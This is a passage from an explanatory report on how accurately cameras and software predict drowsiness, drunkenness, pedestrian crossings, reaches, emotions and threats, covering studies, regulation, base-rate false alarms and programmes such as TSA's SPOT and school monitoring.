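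The potential saving is smaller where people rarely get in the way. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that recalculates the stopping distance around each part of its arm ten times a second, increasing it when the robot speeds up and reducing it when the robot slows down. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no safety interventions, so even a perfect predictor could have saved only that extra time.

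Bricher and Müller cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. Their camera system locates individual body parts, because the contact limits for a hand differ from those for a head. It slows the robot enough that any contact should stay within those limits, but it doesn't prevent every collision. They describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

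### Alarms, coaching and discipline on the road

Crashes are easier to count than injuries from robots, since police and insurers record them. Even so, the official case for the European distraction warning uses estimates of how often distraction contributes to crashes, not of how many crashes the warning prevents. The European Commission cites estimates that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe and may contribute to 16% of fatal collisions in the United States. It says these figures are probably too low, because investigators struggle to establish afterwards whether a driver was distracted.

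The share of crashes that involve distraction is an upper limit on the share a warning could prevent. If distraction causes 20% of crashes, half of those involve a long look down into the cabin, and the warning comes in time to prevent a quarter of that half, it would prevent 2.5% of all crashes. That is an eighth of the original 20%, though it would still be a large number of people across Europe.

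Insurers' claims data could eventually provide a direct measurement of the warning's effect. The warning has been compulsory in all new cars only since July 2026, so a full year of claims under the full requirement can't exist before July 2027. Even then, the effect will be hard to isolate, because automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory in all new cars on the same date as the warning. Comparing drivers who leave the warning on with those who switch it off wouldn't isolate the effect either, since the two groups probably differ in how carefully they drive.

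Truck fleets have used similar cameras for longer, and one study separated the effect of the alarm from the effect of the employer's response. In *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue in Real-World Commercial Transport Operations*, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) analysed data from an Australian fleet whose cameras looked for signs of drowsiness such as drooping eyelids. At first, the cameras ran without giving drivers any feedback. The company then turned on an in-cab alarm that used sound and vibration. Later, staff who monitored the system around the clock also alerted managers, who contacted the driver.

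The alarm alone reduced fatigue events by 66%, and the alarm combined with managers' involvement reduced them by 95%. None of this reduction came from detection alone, because the cameras also detected fatigue during the period without feedback.

It isn't clear why the managers made such a difference. They may have persuaded tired drivers to rest, or drivers may have feared for their jobs. The study had no control group, so other changes in the commercial fleet could have contributed, and it measured what the camera detected, not crashes. One of the researchers, Michael Lenné, worked for Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring systems.

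Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ran a better-controlled test of video coaching, described in *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System (IVMS) to Reduce Risky Driving Behaviors in Commercial Drivers* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017). They collected data from 315 vehicles at two companies over about two years. In one period, a light in the cab alerted drivers when they had made a harsh manoeuvre. In another, supervisors also watched recordings of risky driving with the drivers and coached them.

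The light alone made no significant difference compared with a control group. With coaching added, the adjusted odds of risky driving were about half those in the control group. The contrast with the Australian fleet makes sense, because a drowsiness alarm can rouse a driver before anything happens, while a light that comes on after harsh braking can't prevent it. But the coaching result is ambiguous in the same way as the managers' calls. Drivers may have learned from the videos, or they may have driven more carefully because they knew their boss would see the next one.

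Drivers see some benefit. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study of truck driver fatigue, 33 participants discussed how electronic monitors and work diaries could help with rest and following the rules. The study is useful evidence about drivers' acceptance of these tools, but it doesn't measure an effect on crashes. The review *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* supports fatigue detection in fleets as a supplement to education, a good safety culture and sound management.

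### Measures that infer nothing about intentions

A fence around a robot protects workers whether they trip or walk toward it deliberately. It needs no data about them and can't produce a false alarm, but it prevents a person and the robot from working on the same thing at the same time. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares fenced and unfenced ways of fastening parts to an aircraft fuselage. Some of the fasteners are much harder to reach than others, so it helps to have a person and a robot share the job.

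A light curtain leaves the space open. It projects a row of beams and stops the machine when something interrupts them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the formula for how far the curtain must stand from the danger:

S = K × T + C

K is the assumed approach speed, T is the total time the machine needs to stop, and C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it is detected. In millimetres, C is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, a stopping time of half a second and a d of 30 millimetres, the distance is 928 millimetres. The curtain works without filming or identifying anyone.

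The simplicity depends on knowing how long the machine takes to stop. A walking humanoid robot has no fixed stopping time, because it has to keep its balance and may be mid-step. It can also walk towards the curtain. The calculation for the humanoid therefore uses the longest stopping time that engineers have measured and limits the robot's speed and route. The result doesn't count as a certified distance.

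For drink-driving, the closest equivalent to a physical barrier such as a fence is a breath-test ignition lock, which keeps the engine off until the driver provides a sober breath sample. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies. While the locks were in place, re-arrests for drink-driving were typically 67% lower than in comparison groups. The difference disappeared once the locks were removed, which suggests that they worked by physically preventing people from driving after drinking, not by changing their habits. Results from three of the studies also suggested that the locks reduced alcohol-related crashes.

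An alcohol ignition lock requires the driver to take a test every time they start the car, and a false positive leaves a sober person unable to drive. But the lock collects only an alcohol reading, and courts and licensing authorities mostly order it for people who have already driven drunk, whereas a driver-facing camera monitors every driver for the whole journey.

Employers can also reduce fatigue by shortening shifts. Barger, Cade and colleagues (2005), in *Extended Work Shifts and the Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes among Interns*, collected monthly reports from 2,737 first-year doctors in the United States. The odds of a crash on the way home were 2.3 times as high after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a shorter one, and the odds of a near miss were 5.9 times as high. The difference is large, although the study relied on the doctors' own reports and was not a trial of shorter shifts.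 Shorter shifts also require more staff and more handovers.

Truck companies can act on working hours in a similar way. The electronic diaries mentioned in the driver interviews warn of an approaching rest break by counting hours. An employer can see from the roster who will be driving at the end of a long shift, without putting a camera in the cab. The roster doesn't show who slept badly, so a camera that detects drowsiness could still help those drivers.

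## How accurate are the predictions?

A camera can help a tired driver only if its software can tell tired drivers from alert ones. Researchers test predictors on recordings for which they already know the correct answer. Most predictors are fairly accurate for people and places that resemble their training data, and much less accurate elsewhere. Some score reasonably well despite learning very little about the person they observe.

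Many of the tests report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real case than to a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures how well the software ranks cases before anyone sets a threshold for raising an alarm, so a system with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms.

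### Drowsy, distracted or drunk

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, funded a project called DrIIVE that tried to detect three kinds of impairment with one method. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The reports are new editions of 2022 work, and the alcohol data come from a study published in 2010, so current systems may do better.

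The drivers sat in a real car inside a moving dome at the University of Iowa. The researchers distracted 24 people aged 21 to 34 by having them read messages aloud from a screen and search lists for a piece of music. For the other two conditions, they reused recordings of people driving late at night and of people driving with blood alcohol levels up to 0.10 grams per decilitre.

Each condition needed its own definition of a correct answer. A driver counted as distracted once an eye tracker had recorded a total of more than two seconds looking away from the road. A driver counted as drowsy if the car left its lane and reviewers watching the video attributed this to sleepiness. For alcohol, the researchers used the measured blood level.

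The detectors relied mainly on the car's own signals, such as steering, braking and position in the lane. They combined the outputs of many decision trees to classify the driver as impaired or not, then adjusted the result using the recent past, since a driver who was drowsy a minute ago probably still is. The researchers tested the detectors on people whose data they had not used in training.

| | Distraction | Drowsiness | Alcohol |
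|---|---|---|---|
| Driving data behind each estimate | 1 second | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| AUC, car's signals alone | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| AUC, signals compared with the driver's own normal driving | No improvement | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| AUC, head position added to the better of the two | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Real cases caught by the version with the highest AUC | 70% | 89% | 89% |
| Normal cases it wrongly flagged | 5% | 32% | 41% |

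The alcohol detector was no more accurate than guessing when it used the car's signals alone. It became useful only when the software compared each person's driving with that person's sober driving. That comparison requires a personal record, like the log of a worker's past reaches. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that outside a laboratory, a car has no blood alcohol reading to show which trips were sober.

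Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not show this difference. Both alcohol detectors were right 68% of the time, although the first caught 3% of the drunk cases and the second 89%. The first was right that often because it classified almost every case as sober, and about two thirds of them were. The distraction detector with head position was right 93% of the time, but its published rates imply that drivers were distracted for only about 6% of the test, so a system that never gave a warning would have been right about 94% of the time.

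The detectors also confused one condition with another. When the researchers ran the drowsiness detector on the distraction recordings, it wrongly flagged 62% of cases, even though those people were driving in the daytime with tasks to keep them busy. The alcohol detector raised no false alarms for distracted drivers. For sober but drowsy drivers, the decision trees' vote was wrong in 9% of cases, and the second step, meant to improve the estimate, raised that to 89%. Adding head position seems to have solved the problem, but the result shows that such a system could easily mistake a tired person for a drunk one.

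Adding the time of day reduced the drowsiness detector's false alarms, because nearly all the drowsy driving took place at night. Some of that gain probably comes from knowing the hour rather than from detecting drowsiness better, so a wide-awake nurse driving to a night shift could get more false alarms.

Confusing tiredness with drunkenness matters more if the car responds drastically. In 2021 the US Congress told NHTSA to require new cars to have technology that prevents impaired driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) listed distinguishing between types of impairment and avoiding false positives among the technical obstacles. The agency had not issued the requirement by June 2026.

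A camera that measures the eyes directly doesn't reliably detect alcohol impairment either. In *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment...*, Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026) had 36 adults drive a simulator sober and at four levels of breath alcohol. They compared a model based on eye opening, pupil size and gaze with police officers who watched videos of the same people. At the lower limit of 0.05, the model and the officers both had an AUC of 0.75. At 0.08, the usual legal limit in the United States, the model scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64. The researchers concluded that neither would be accurate enough without further confirmation, such as a breath test.

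The DrIIVE researchers also tested whether drowsiness alerts improve driving. Forty-eight people drove twice, once between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. and once between 2 and 6 a.m. Half received a single kind of alert, and the other half received one that escalated through three stages if the drowsiness continued. Compared with 24 people in an earlier study who had no alerts, the drivers who received alerts felt just as sleepy but kept to their lane more steadily. They also had somewhat fewer drowsy lane departures, although that reduction was only marginally significant.

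During the later drives, the staged alerts worked better than the single ones. It made no clear difference whether the alert was a sound with an icon, a vibrating seat or both. The staged alerts also became more noticeable as they escalated, which may explain their advantage. The participants couldn't pull over and sleep, so the trial doesn't show whether alerts would persuade anyone to do so.

### Eyes on the road, attention elsewhere

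A system can correctly measure where a driver is looking and still be wrong about whether the driver is paying attention. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two examples. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles an hour, killing three people. Both cars were steering themselves and controlling their own speed while a camera checked whether the driver was watching the road.

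In San Antonio, the driver looked at the car's central screen for four of the last five seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. His glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, too short for him to notice the stopped car. But each one reset the timer for the next alert, which came only after he had looked away for five seconds without a break. He had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

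Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, already has a stricter test. To earn top marks, a system must react when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Software with that rule would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again. It could have used the same camera, because the fault was in how the software added up the glances.

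In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators suspected that she was looking at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. They had a test driver hold a phone there in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system registered a look through the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, it correctly registered a look at the instruments. The test used only one driver and one car, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often. The Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired, so a correct reading might not have prevented the crash.

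NHTSA's *Assessment of Contextual Driver Monitoring Systems (DMS)* (2026) proposes a simulator study with 48 people to test whether driver monitoring works better with more kinds of data. Some would drive with a conventional system that measures gaze and head position. Others would use a "contextual" system that also tracks heart rate, the car's movements and hazards outside, so it can check whether the driver has looked at a hazard. Participants would read out numbers from a tablet on each of four ten-minute drives, and an obstruction would suddenly appear on the last one. They would also rate how comfortable they are with the monitoring.

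National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes the proposal as a step towards the requirement Congress ordered. The contextual system might have helped in San Antonio, because it would check whether the driver had glanced at the stopped car. It would help less with the Philadelphia error if the camera still mistook the phone for the road. Drivers would have to let the car monitor their hearts as well as their eyes.

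### Turns and lane changes

Drivers usually decide to turn before the car starts turning, so predicting a turn comes closer to inferring an intention. An early system, described in *Brain4Cars* (2016), combined video of the driver's face with information about the road to predict turns and lane changes an average of 3.5 seconds ahead. Its precision (positive predictive value) was 84.5%, and its recall, the share of real manoeuvres it predicted, was 77.1%. Better face tracking raised precision to 90.5% and recall to 87.4%. By 2021, one method had reached about 94% precision and 98% recall on the same data, according to the survey in *Predicting Driver Intention Using Deep Neural Network* (2021).

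The systems would be less accurate on an ordinary trip than these figures suggest. The recordings are five-second clips, and 61% of them end in a turn or lane change, according to the counts in *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Most five-second stretches of real driving don't, so there are far more chances for false alarms. The scoring also raised the figures. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Driver Activity Anticipation via Sensory-Fusion Architecture* (2015), an earlier paper on the approach, explains that the researchers chose the threshold for each method that gave the best combination of precision and recall. A carmaker has to set the threshold before knowing what drivers will do.

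### Pedestrians about to cross

Self-driving cars need to predict whether a person at the roadside will step into the road. Most research on this uses two collections of video filmed from cars, JAAD and PIE. JAAD contains 346 short clips from North America and Europe. PIE contains more than six hours of video from Toronto, all in clear weather (*TrajFusionNet*, 2025). In the standard test, the software gets about half a second of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

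Some published scores are hardly better than giving the same answer every time. *ACIT* (2025) reports 70% accuracy on the part of JAAD that has detailed behaviour labels. But 495 of the 686 pedestrians in that part cross the road, so always predicting a crossing would be right for about 72% of them. (The share in the test clips may differ a little.) On the whole of JAAD, which adds 2,100 people who are mostly well away from the road, *ACIT* reports 89%, while always predicting no crossing would score about 82%. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) also reports 89% on the full collection, with a precision of 70%, so three in ten of the people predicted to cross did not.

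Performance drops further when predictors are tested on streets they weren't trained on. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained eleven predictors on one collection and tested them on the other. All eleven performed worse, some of them worse than guessing at random in proportion to the overall share of pedestrians who crossed. Generic video models that had looked weak in the usual tests did as well in this one as models designed for pedestrians.

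Gesnouin and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Across a large group of pedestrians, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Two models had nearly the same AUC on PIE, 0.58 and 0.59, but one model's confidence was off by an average of 9 percentage points and the other's by 17. These errors matter for any system that acts when a probability passes a threshold, as the assembly robot does at 0.8.

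A prediction one or two seconds ahead may also come too late. Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. They found that only 14 of 40 papers tested predictions more than two seconds ahead. Newer work such as *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still predicts only one or two seconds ahead.

Their own system combines a model that tracks movement with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. On PIE it had an AUC of 0.89 at three seconds and 0.84 at four. They then tested several systems on JAAD without training them on it. Three older movement-based models fell to between 0.44 and 0.56 at three and four seconds, about the level of chance. The vision-language model alone did best, with 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four. JAAD had only 59 test cases at four seconds, too few to rule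 out luck.

Accuracy was misleading again in this test. An older model, ViCross, had the highest accuracy of any system on JAAD at four seconds, at 70%. It achieved this by predicting that almost nobody would cross, and 66% of the pedestrians did not cross.

Vinkestijn and You also measured which signs of an intention appear early. Four seconds before the event, 73% of the people who went on to cross had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not. The groups differed much less in how many were moving towards the road (38% and 30%). About 27% of the PIE cases four seconds ahead were crossers, so if a system relied on head direction alone, about 42% of its crossing predictions would be right.

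Some of the most useful information had nothing to do with the pedestrian's body. The vision-language model's AUC at four seconds was 0.78 when it was told to use all seven cues, 0.77 with only the traffic light, 0.75 with only the car's speed, and 0.72 with only head and gaze. The model saw the same video each time, so these figures don't isolate each cue perfectly.

The car's speed is a questionable cue for a safety system. People drove the cars that recorded the PIE dataset, and drivers often slow down when they see someone about to cross, so the software can predict the crossing partly from the driver's reaction. A self-driving car that waits for the prediction before it brakes would give the software no such reaction to use.

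### Reaching for a part

Reaching at a workbench should be easier to predict because there are few possible targets. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2015), in *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion*, recorded people reaching for known targets and trained software to recognise each movement from its beginning. On average, the software identified the correct target at least 70% of the time from the first third of the reach, less than half a second of movement.

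The prediction comes early enough for a robot to start moving out of the way. But if a worker makes 200 reaches in a shift, an accuracy of 70% means 60 wrong predictions. The assembly robot waits for more of the movement before it makes a prediction, but it still made false detections. Huang and colleagues tested it on one task in one laboratory, so its error rate on a factory floor is unknown.

### Faces and voices

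Software that infers emotions from faces is limited by how much facial movements reveal about what people feel, which better cameras can't change. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed more than a thousand studies on this question. It examined several issues, including how reliably an emotion produces a particular expression and how specific that expression is to the emotion.

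Anger and scowling are only weakly linked in either direction. In the studies Barrett and colleagues reviewed, angry people scowled roughly 30% of the time. That is more often than chance, but a system looking for scowls would miss most anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or in pain, so many of its alarms would be wrong. The links also varied between cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues argued that a scowl on its own is poor evidence of anger, not that faces carry no information.

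Much of the earlier evidence for a close link between facial expressions and emotions came from photographs of posed expressions. Researchers showed people an exaggerated scowl and a short list of emotion words, and most picked "anger", but agreement fell without the list. Software trained on such pictures learns what people think anger looks like. Recordings of emotional speech are often acted too. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection, 24 professional actors speak two fixed sentences in different emotional tones, and they may sound nothing like a frightened passenger on a noisy platform.

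Some developers have responded by arguing for more data and more context. Alan Cowen, who founded the emotion-measurement company Hume AI, and his colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries for *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They found that certain expressions occur in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, across much of the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary. But the study did not measure what the people in the videos felt, and an average over millions of faces is weak evidence of whether one passenger is angry.

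Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the emotion-reading function of its face analysis service, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are.

A third option is to train a model to connect faces and sounds directly with violence, without first identifying anger, as Penchala and colleagues did. Barrett's findings don't rule this out, but they remove one reason to expect it to work in new places, because angry people don't reliably look alike.

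### What a correct answer means

Researchers cannot observe intentions directly, so they usually substitute what the person did next. *PIE* (2019) instead defines intention as a state of mind that observers can only infer from behaviour. It therefore uses the judgments of a large group of people, who watched videos of pedestrians and said whether each one wanted to cross. Their answers were pooled into a probability.

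In *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) report that their model estimated pedestrians' intentions with 79% accuracy. The figure measures how often the model agreed with people who watched the videos. If those viewers tend to misread a certain kind of pedestrian, a model that makes the same mistake gets a higher score.

Scoring predictions against what people did creates a different error. In one PIE example that Vinkestijn and You discuss, a person waits at a crosswalk with their head turned to the road and doesn't cross. All the older models had predicted a crossing four seconds ahead, and the test counted this as a mistake. The person may well have wanted to cross but decided the gap in traffic was too small, in which case the models were right about the intention.

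A car's braking system has to predict what a pedestrian will do, which is different from knowing what the pedestrian intends. The difference becomes more serious when someone faces consequences for a predicted intention, because a person who considers doing something and then decides against it looks the same, until the moment of decision, as one who goes ahead.

A prediction can also change the behavior it predicts. If a car slows down because its software expects a pedestrian to cross, the pedestrian may cross because the car slowed. Tests on recorded video don't capture this effect, since the people in the recording can't respond to the software.

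Acted behaviour also makes accuracy harder to judge. Some of the violent clips in Penchala and colleagues' test came from films, where actors and camera operators make sure the audience can see what is about to happen. The distracted drivers in the DrIIVE project performed tasks on a fixed screen, whereas a real driver might turn to a child in the back seat or search the floor for a dropped phone.

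### Who gets more of the errors

An average score can hide large differences between people. The DrIIVE results suggest that drivers differ substantially, because comparing them with their own normal driving raised the AUC for drowsiness from 0.64 to 0.83. Without a personal baseline, a driver who is normally a little unsteady is more likely to seem impaired. The participants in the distraction and alert studies were all between 21 and 34, so the project offers little evidence about older drivers.

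Clearer measurements exist for other kinds of face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial emotion readers on official photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players on average, and one rated Black players as angrier even when the players smiled to a similar degree. These systems are old and none of them monitored drivers, so the numbers don't carry over to a modern car, but they show that good average accuracy doesn't guarantee good accuracy for every group.

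Eye shape could directly affect drowsiness warnings. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. A person with drooping eyelids may exceed a fixed limit while fully awake. Reflections on glasses can also hide the eyes. Carmakers could publish their error rates for these groups, but the European spot check doesn't require it. The check also uses only one driver, so it couldn't reveal differences between groups. A personal baseline might help with drooping eyelids, but it would require storing a baseline for each driver.

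Prediction errors about disabled people are harder to fix by adding data. Jutta Treviranus, who studies inclusive design in Toronto, has described testing simulated self-driving cars with the movements of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The software predicted that she would roll away from the crossing, and the simulated cars drove into her. After the developers trained it on more examples of people in wheelchairs, it made the same mistake with greater confidence, because most people in wheelchairs move forwards.

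## What happens when the predicted event is rare?

Even if a detector works equally well for every group, most of its alarms could be false when the event it predicts is rare, as violence in a subway station is. The US law on impaired driving shows this problem on a much larger scale.

### The American requirement

In Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, Congress told NHTSA to issue a rule on detecting impaired drivers within three years. The car may judge impairment from how the person drives, measure whether their blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, or do both. Detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that nobody in the car has to do anything, so an ordinary breath-test lock wouldn't qualify.

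The Act allows up to three more years if a standard can't yet meet the usual legal requirements, and NHTSA must explain the delay to Congress every year. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule by late October 2026. House Republicans tried to block the mandate but failed, according to NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026).

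In its February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA gave several reasons for the delay. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver has reached the blood alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. Most driver-facing cameras are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness instead. A federal standard also needs a test precise enough for a carmaker to know in advance whether a car will pass. NHTSA is still developing that test, using a device that imitates a drunk person's breath. The agency is also concerned about how many mistakes even an excellent detector would make.

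### One trip in 1,800

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips in the United States in 2022 and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but if each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver.

Suppose every car had a detector that caught 99.9% of drunk trips (its sensitivity) and left 99.9% of sober trips alone (its specificity).

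| | Drunk trips | Sober trips |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 million | 226.9 billion |
| Detector raises an alarm | 126.9 million | 226.9 million |
| Detector stays silent | 0.1 million | 226.6 billion |

The detector would miss almost nobody, but it would also flag about 227 million sober trips. Only 36% of its alarms would be right.

The odds calculation from the two-bin example gives the same answer. Before the alarm, the odds that the driver is drunk are 1 to 1,786. An alarm multiplies them by 0.999/0.001, or 999, giving about 0.56 to 1. The alarm is very strong evidence, but drunk driving is so rare that the driver is still more likely to be sober. A person who never drinks and makes three trips a day would get a false alarm about once a year.

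NHTSA's own figure is lower. The agency says 99.9% accuracy could result in "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers whom the car wrongly restricts and drunk drivers whom it fails to restrict. It doesn't explain how it reached this figure. It may have been considering the early years of a rule, when few cars would have the technology. If those cars made one in twenty of all trips, they would flag about 11 million sober trips a year.

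NHTSA also doesn't define "accuracy". If it means overall accuracy, a car that never raised an alarm would do better, at 99.94%.

If the DrIIVE alcohol detector made one decision per trip on American roads and had the same error rates as in the simulator, about one alarm in 800 would be right. A detector that caught 99.9% of drunk trips could wrongly flag only one sober trip in about 16,000 if nine in ten of its alarms were to be right. NHTSA says it knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9%.

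A higher base rate would make a larger share of the alarms correct. If there were five times as many drunk trips as the estimate suggests, 74% of the alarms from the 99.9% detector would be correct. A regulator can raise the base rate by testing only people who are more likely to drive drunk, as courts do with ignition locks.

A detector can correctly identify a drunk driver who would not have crashed. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the legal alcohol limit, or roughly one death for every 10,000 episodes of impaired driving. Almost all the drunk trips that a detector stopped would therefore have ended without a death, although these deaths made up about 30% of all road deaths. If the detector prevented all of them, it would flag about 18,000 sober trips for each life saved. Whether that is too many depends on what the car does when it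 flags a sober driver.

### From a chime to a car that won't start

If the car only chimes, and each false chime takes up five seconds of a driver's attention, 227 million of them add up to about 315,000 hours a year across the country. If the car refuses to start and each refusal delays the driver by half an hour, the total is 113 million hours. The delay would also endanger some of those drivers, for example if they were trying to get to a hospital or away from a violent partner. If the car alerted the police instead, a sober driver might have to prove their innocence at the roadside.

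The timing of the response also matters. NHTSA told Congress in December 2024 that preventing a car from moving is probably effective if the car detects alcohol before the trip begins. Once the car is on the road, stopping it in its lane could cause another vehicle to hit it or strand the driver somewhere unfamiliar. Drunk drivers face these risks too, so even a correct alarm can cause harm.

A chime does the least harm when it sounds by mistake, but it also does the least to address drunk driving. When NHTSA first asked for public comments, it pointed out that a safety system might help a distracted or drowsy person pay attention again but may not make a drunk person any less drunk. In a later notice, the agency nevertheless proposed research on a milder option, a dashboard indicator for drunk driving.

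Mild alarms have side effects. NHTSA worries that a distraction warning could teach drivers that it is fine to look away for slightly less time than it takes to trigger one. Drivers who hear many false chimes may also start to ignore them.

### Looking for bad intentions at airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has tried to predict deliberate harm among far more people than any laboratory could assemble. Its programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), used trained officers instead of software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT in *Aviation Security* (2013).

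Officers watched passengers in the security line, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Anyone whose score passed a threshold went to a second stage, where officers searched them and their belongings, checked their documents and talked casually with them. If the passenger scored more points there, or the officers found something like a forged document, the officers called the police. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports, and it had cost about $900 million since 2007.

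The auditors found no good evidence that it worked. They looked at four reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people trying to spot deception from behaviour were right about 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. In one of the reviews, people with relevant training, such as police officers, did no better than anyone else.

At that level of accuracy, a judgement about a passenger carries almost no information. If the 54% applied equally to liars and to honest people, a verdict of "deceptive" would multiply the odds that a passenger was lying by 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. About 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at these airports in two years. Even if a thousand of them had been planning an attack, the verdict would raise the chance that a given passenger was one of the thousand from 1 in 1.3 million to about 1 in 1.1 million. A detector with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity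 would have flagged nearly all of the thousand, but also 1.3 million innocent people.

Attackers are too rare to count, so a 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security counted "high-risk" passengers instead, meaning those who had forged documents or seriously prohibited items, or whom the police arrested. Passengers the officers picked out were high-risk more often than passengers chosen at random. But the officers knew which passengers were the random ones, and the airports collected the data unevenly.

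The result would be hard to interpret even without those flaws, because someone with a forged document usually isn't planning to attack an aircraft. GAO also cites a 2008 report by the JASON Program Office for the Department of Defense, which criticised studies for counting success at catching drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success at catching terrorists. JASON found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness could be used to infer someone's intentions.

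A small study of a similar programme abroad suggests that observers may be responding to passengers' physical characteristics instead. Security officials questioned passengers picked for their behaviour more often than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behaviour with people who had similar physical characteristics. They concluded that the first result was mostly due to profiling.

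GAO concluded that nobody had shown that behavioural signs work, not that they never can. The department rejected GAO's advice to limit funding, but TSA later cut the number of officers from about 3,100 to 2,600 and shortened its list of signs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. GAO then checked the new list and reported in *Aviation Security* (2017) that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs.

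Software might read behaviour more consistently than people do, and GAO mentions early research on combining movement, voice and brief facial expressions. But the software would still have to find very few attackers among a very large number of nervous travellers.

### Alerts about schoolchildren

Some American schools use software that checks for signs of danger in what students write, send and look up on their school accounts. One such product, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025).

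A little over a third of the alerts were therefore worth attention. This is a higher share than in the airport programme, but the software searches for many kinds of trouble, including signs that students might harm themselves, and these are far more common than plans to attack a school. An alert that deserved a conversation with a counsellor counts as a success here even if nobody was in danger. The figure also does not account for the students whom the software missed. Technology companies do not disclose their rates of false alerts, so outsiders can see them only where a school keeps its own count.

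Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of those enrolled, in the district that includes the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, according to a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation republished by Value the Markets as *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the arts school, the alerts involved about one in four students. If one student in the district had been planning an attack and the software had caught them, they would have been one of the nearly 2,200 students flagged that year.

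One girl at the arts school had to go to the principal's office because she had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe but thought it could be "a bit much". A counsellor at another school in the district saw a benefit even in alerts like this, because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know.

That may be a fair description of a false alarm that ends in a friendly talk, but other responses are much harsher. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children who go through an involuntary mental health examination remember it as traumatic. The Lawrence Journal-World reports that students in Lawrence have sued their district over the software, calling it a dragnet search of students whom nobody suspects of anything.

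### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

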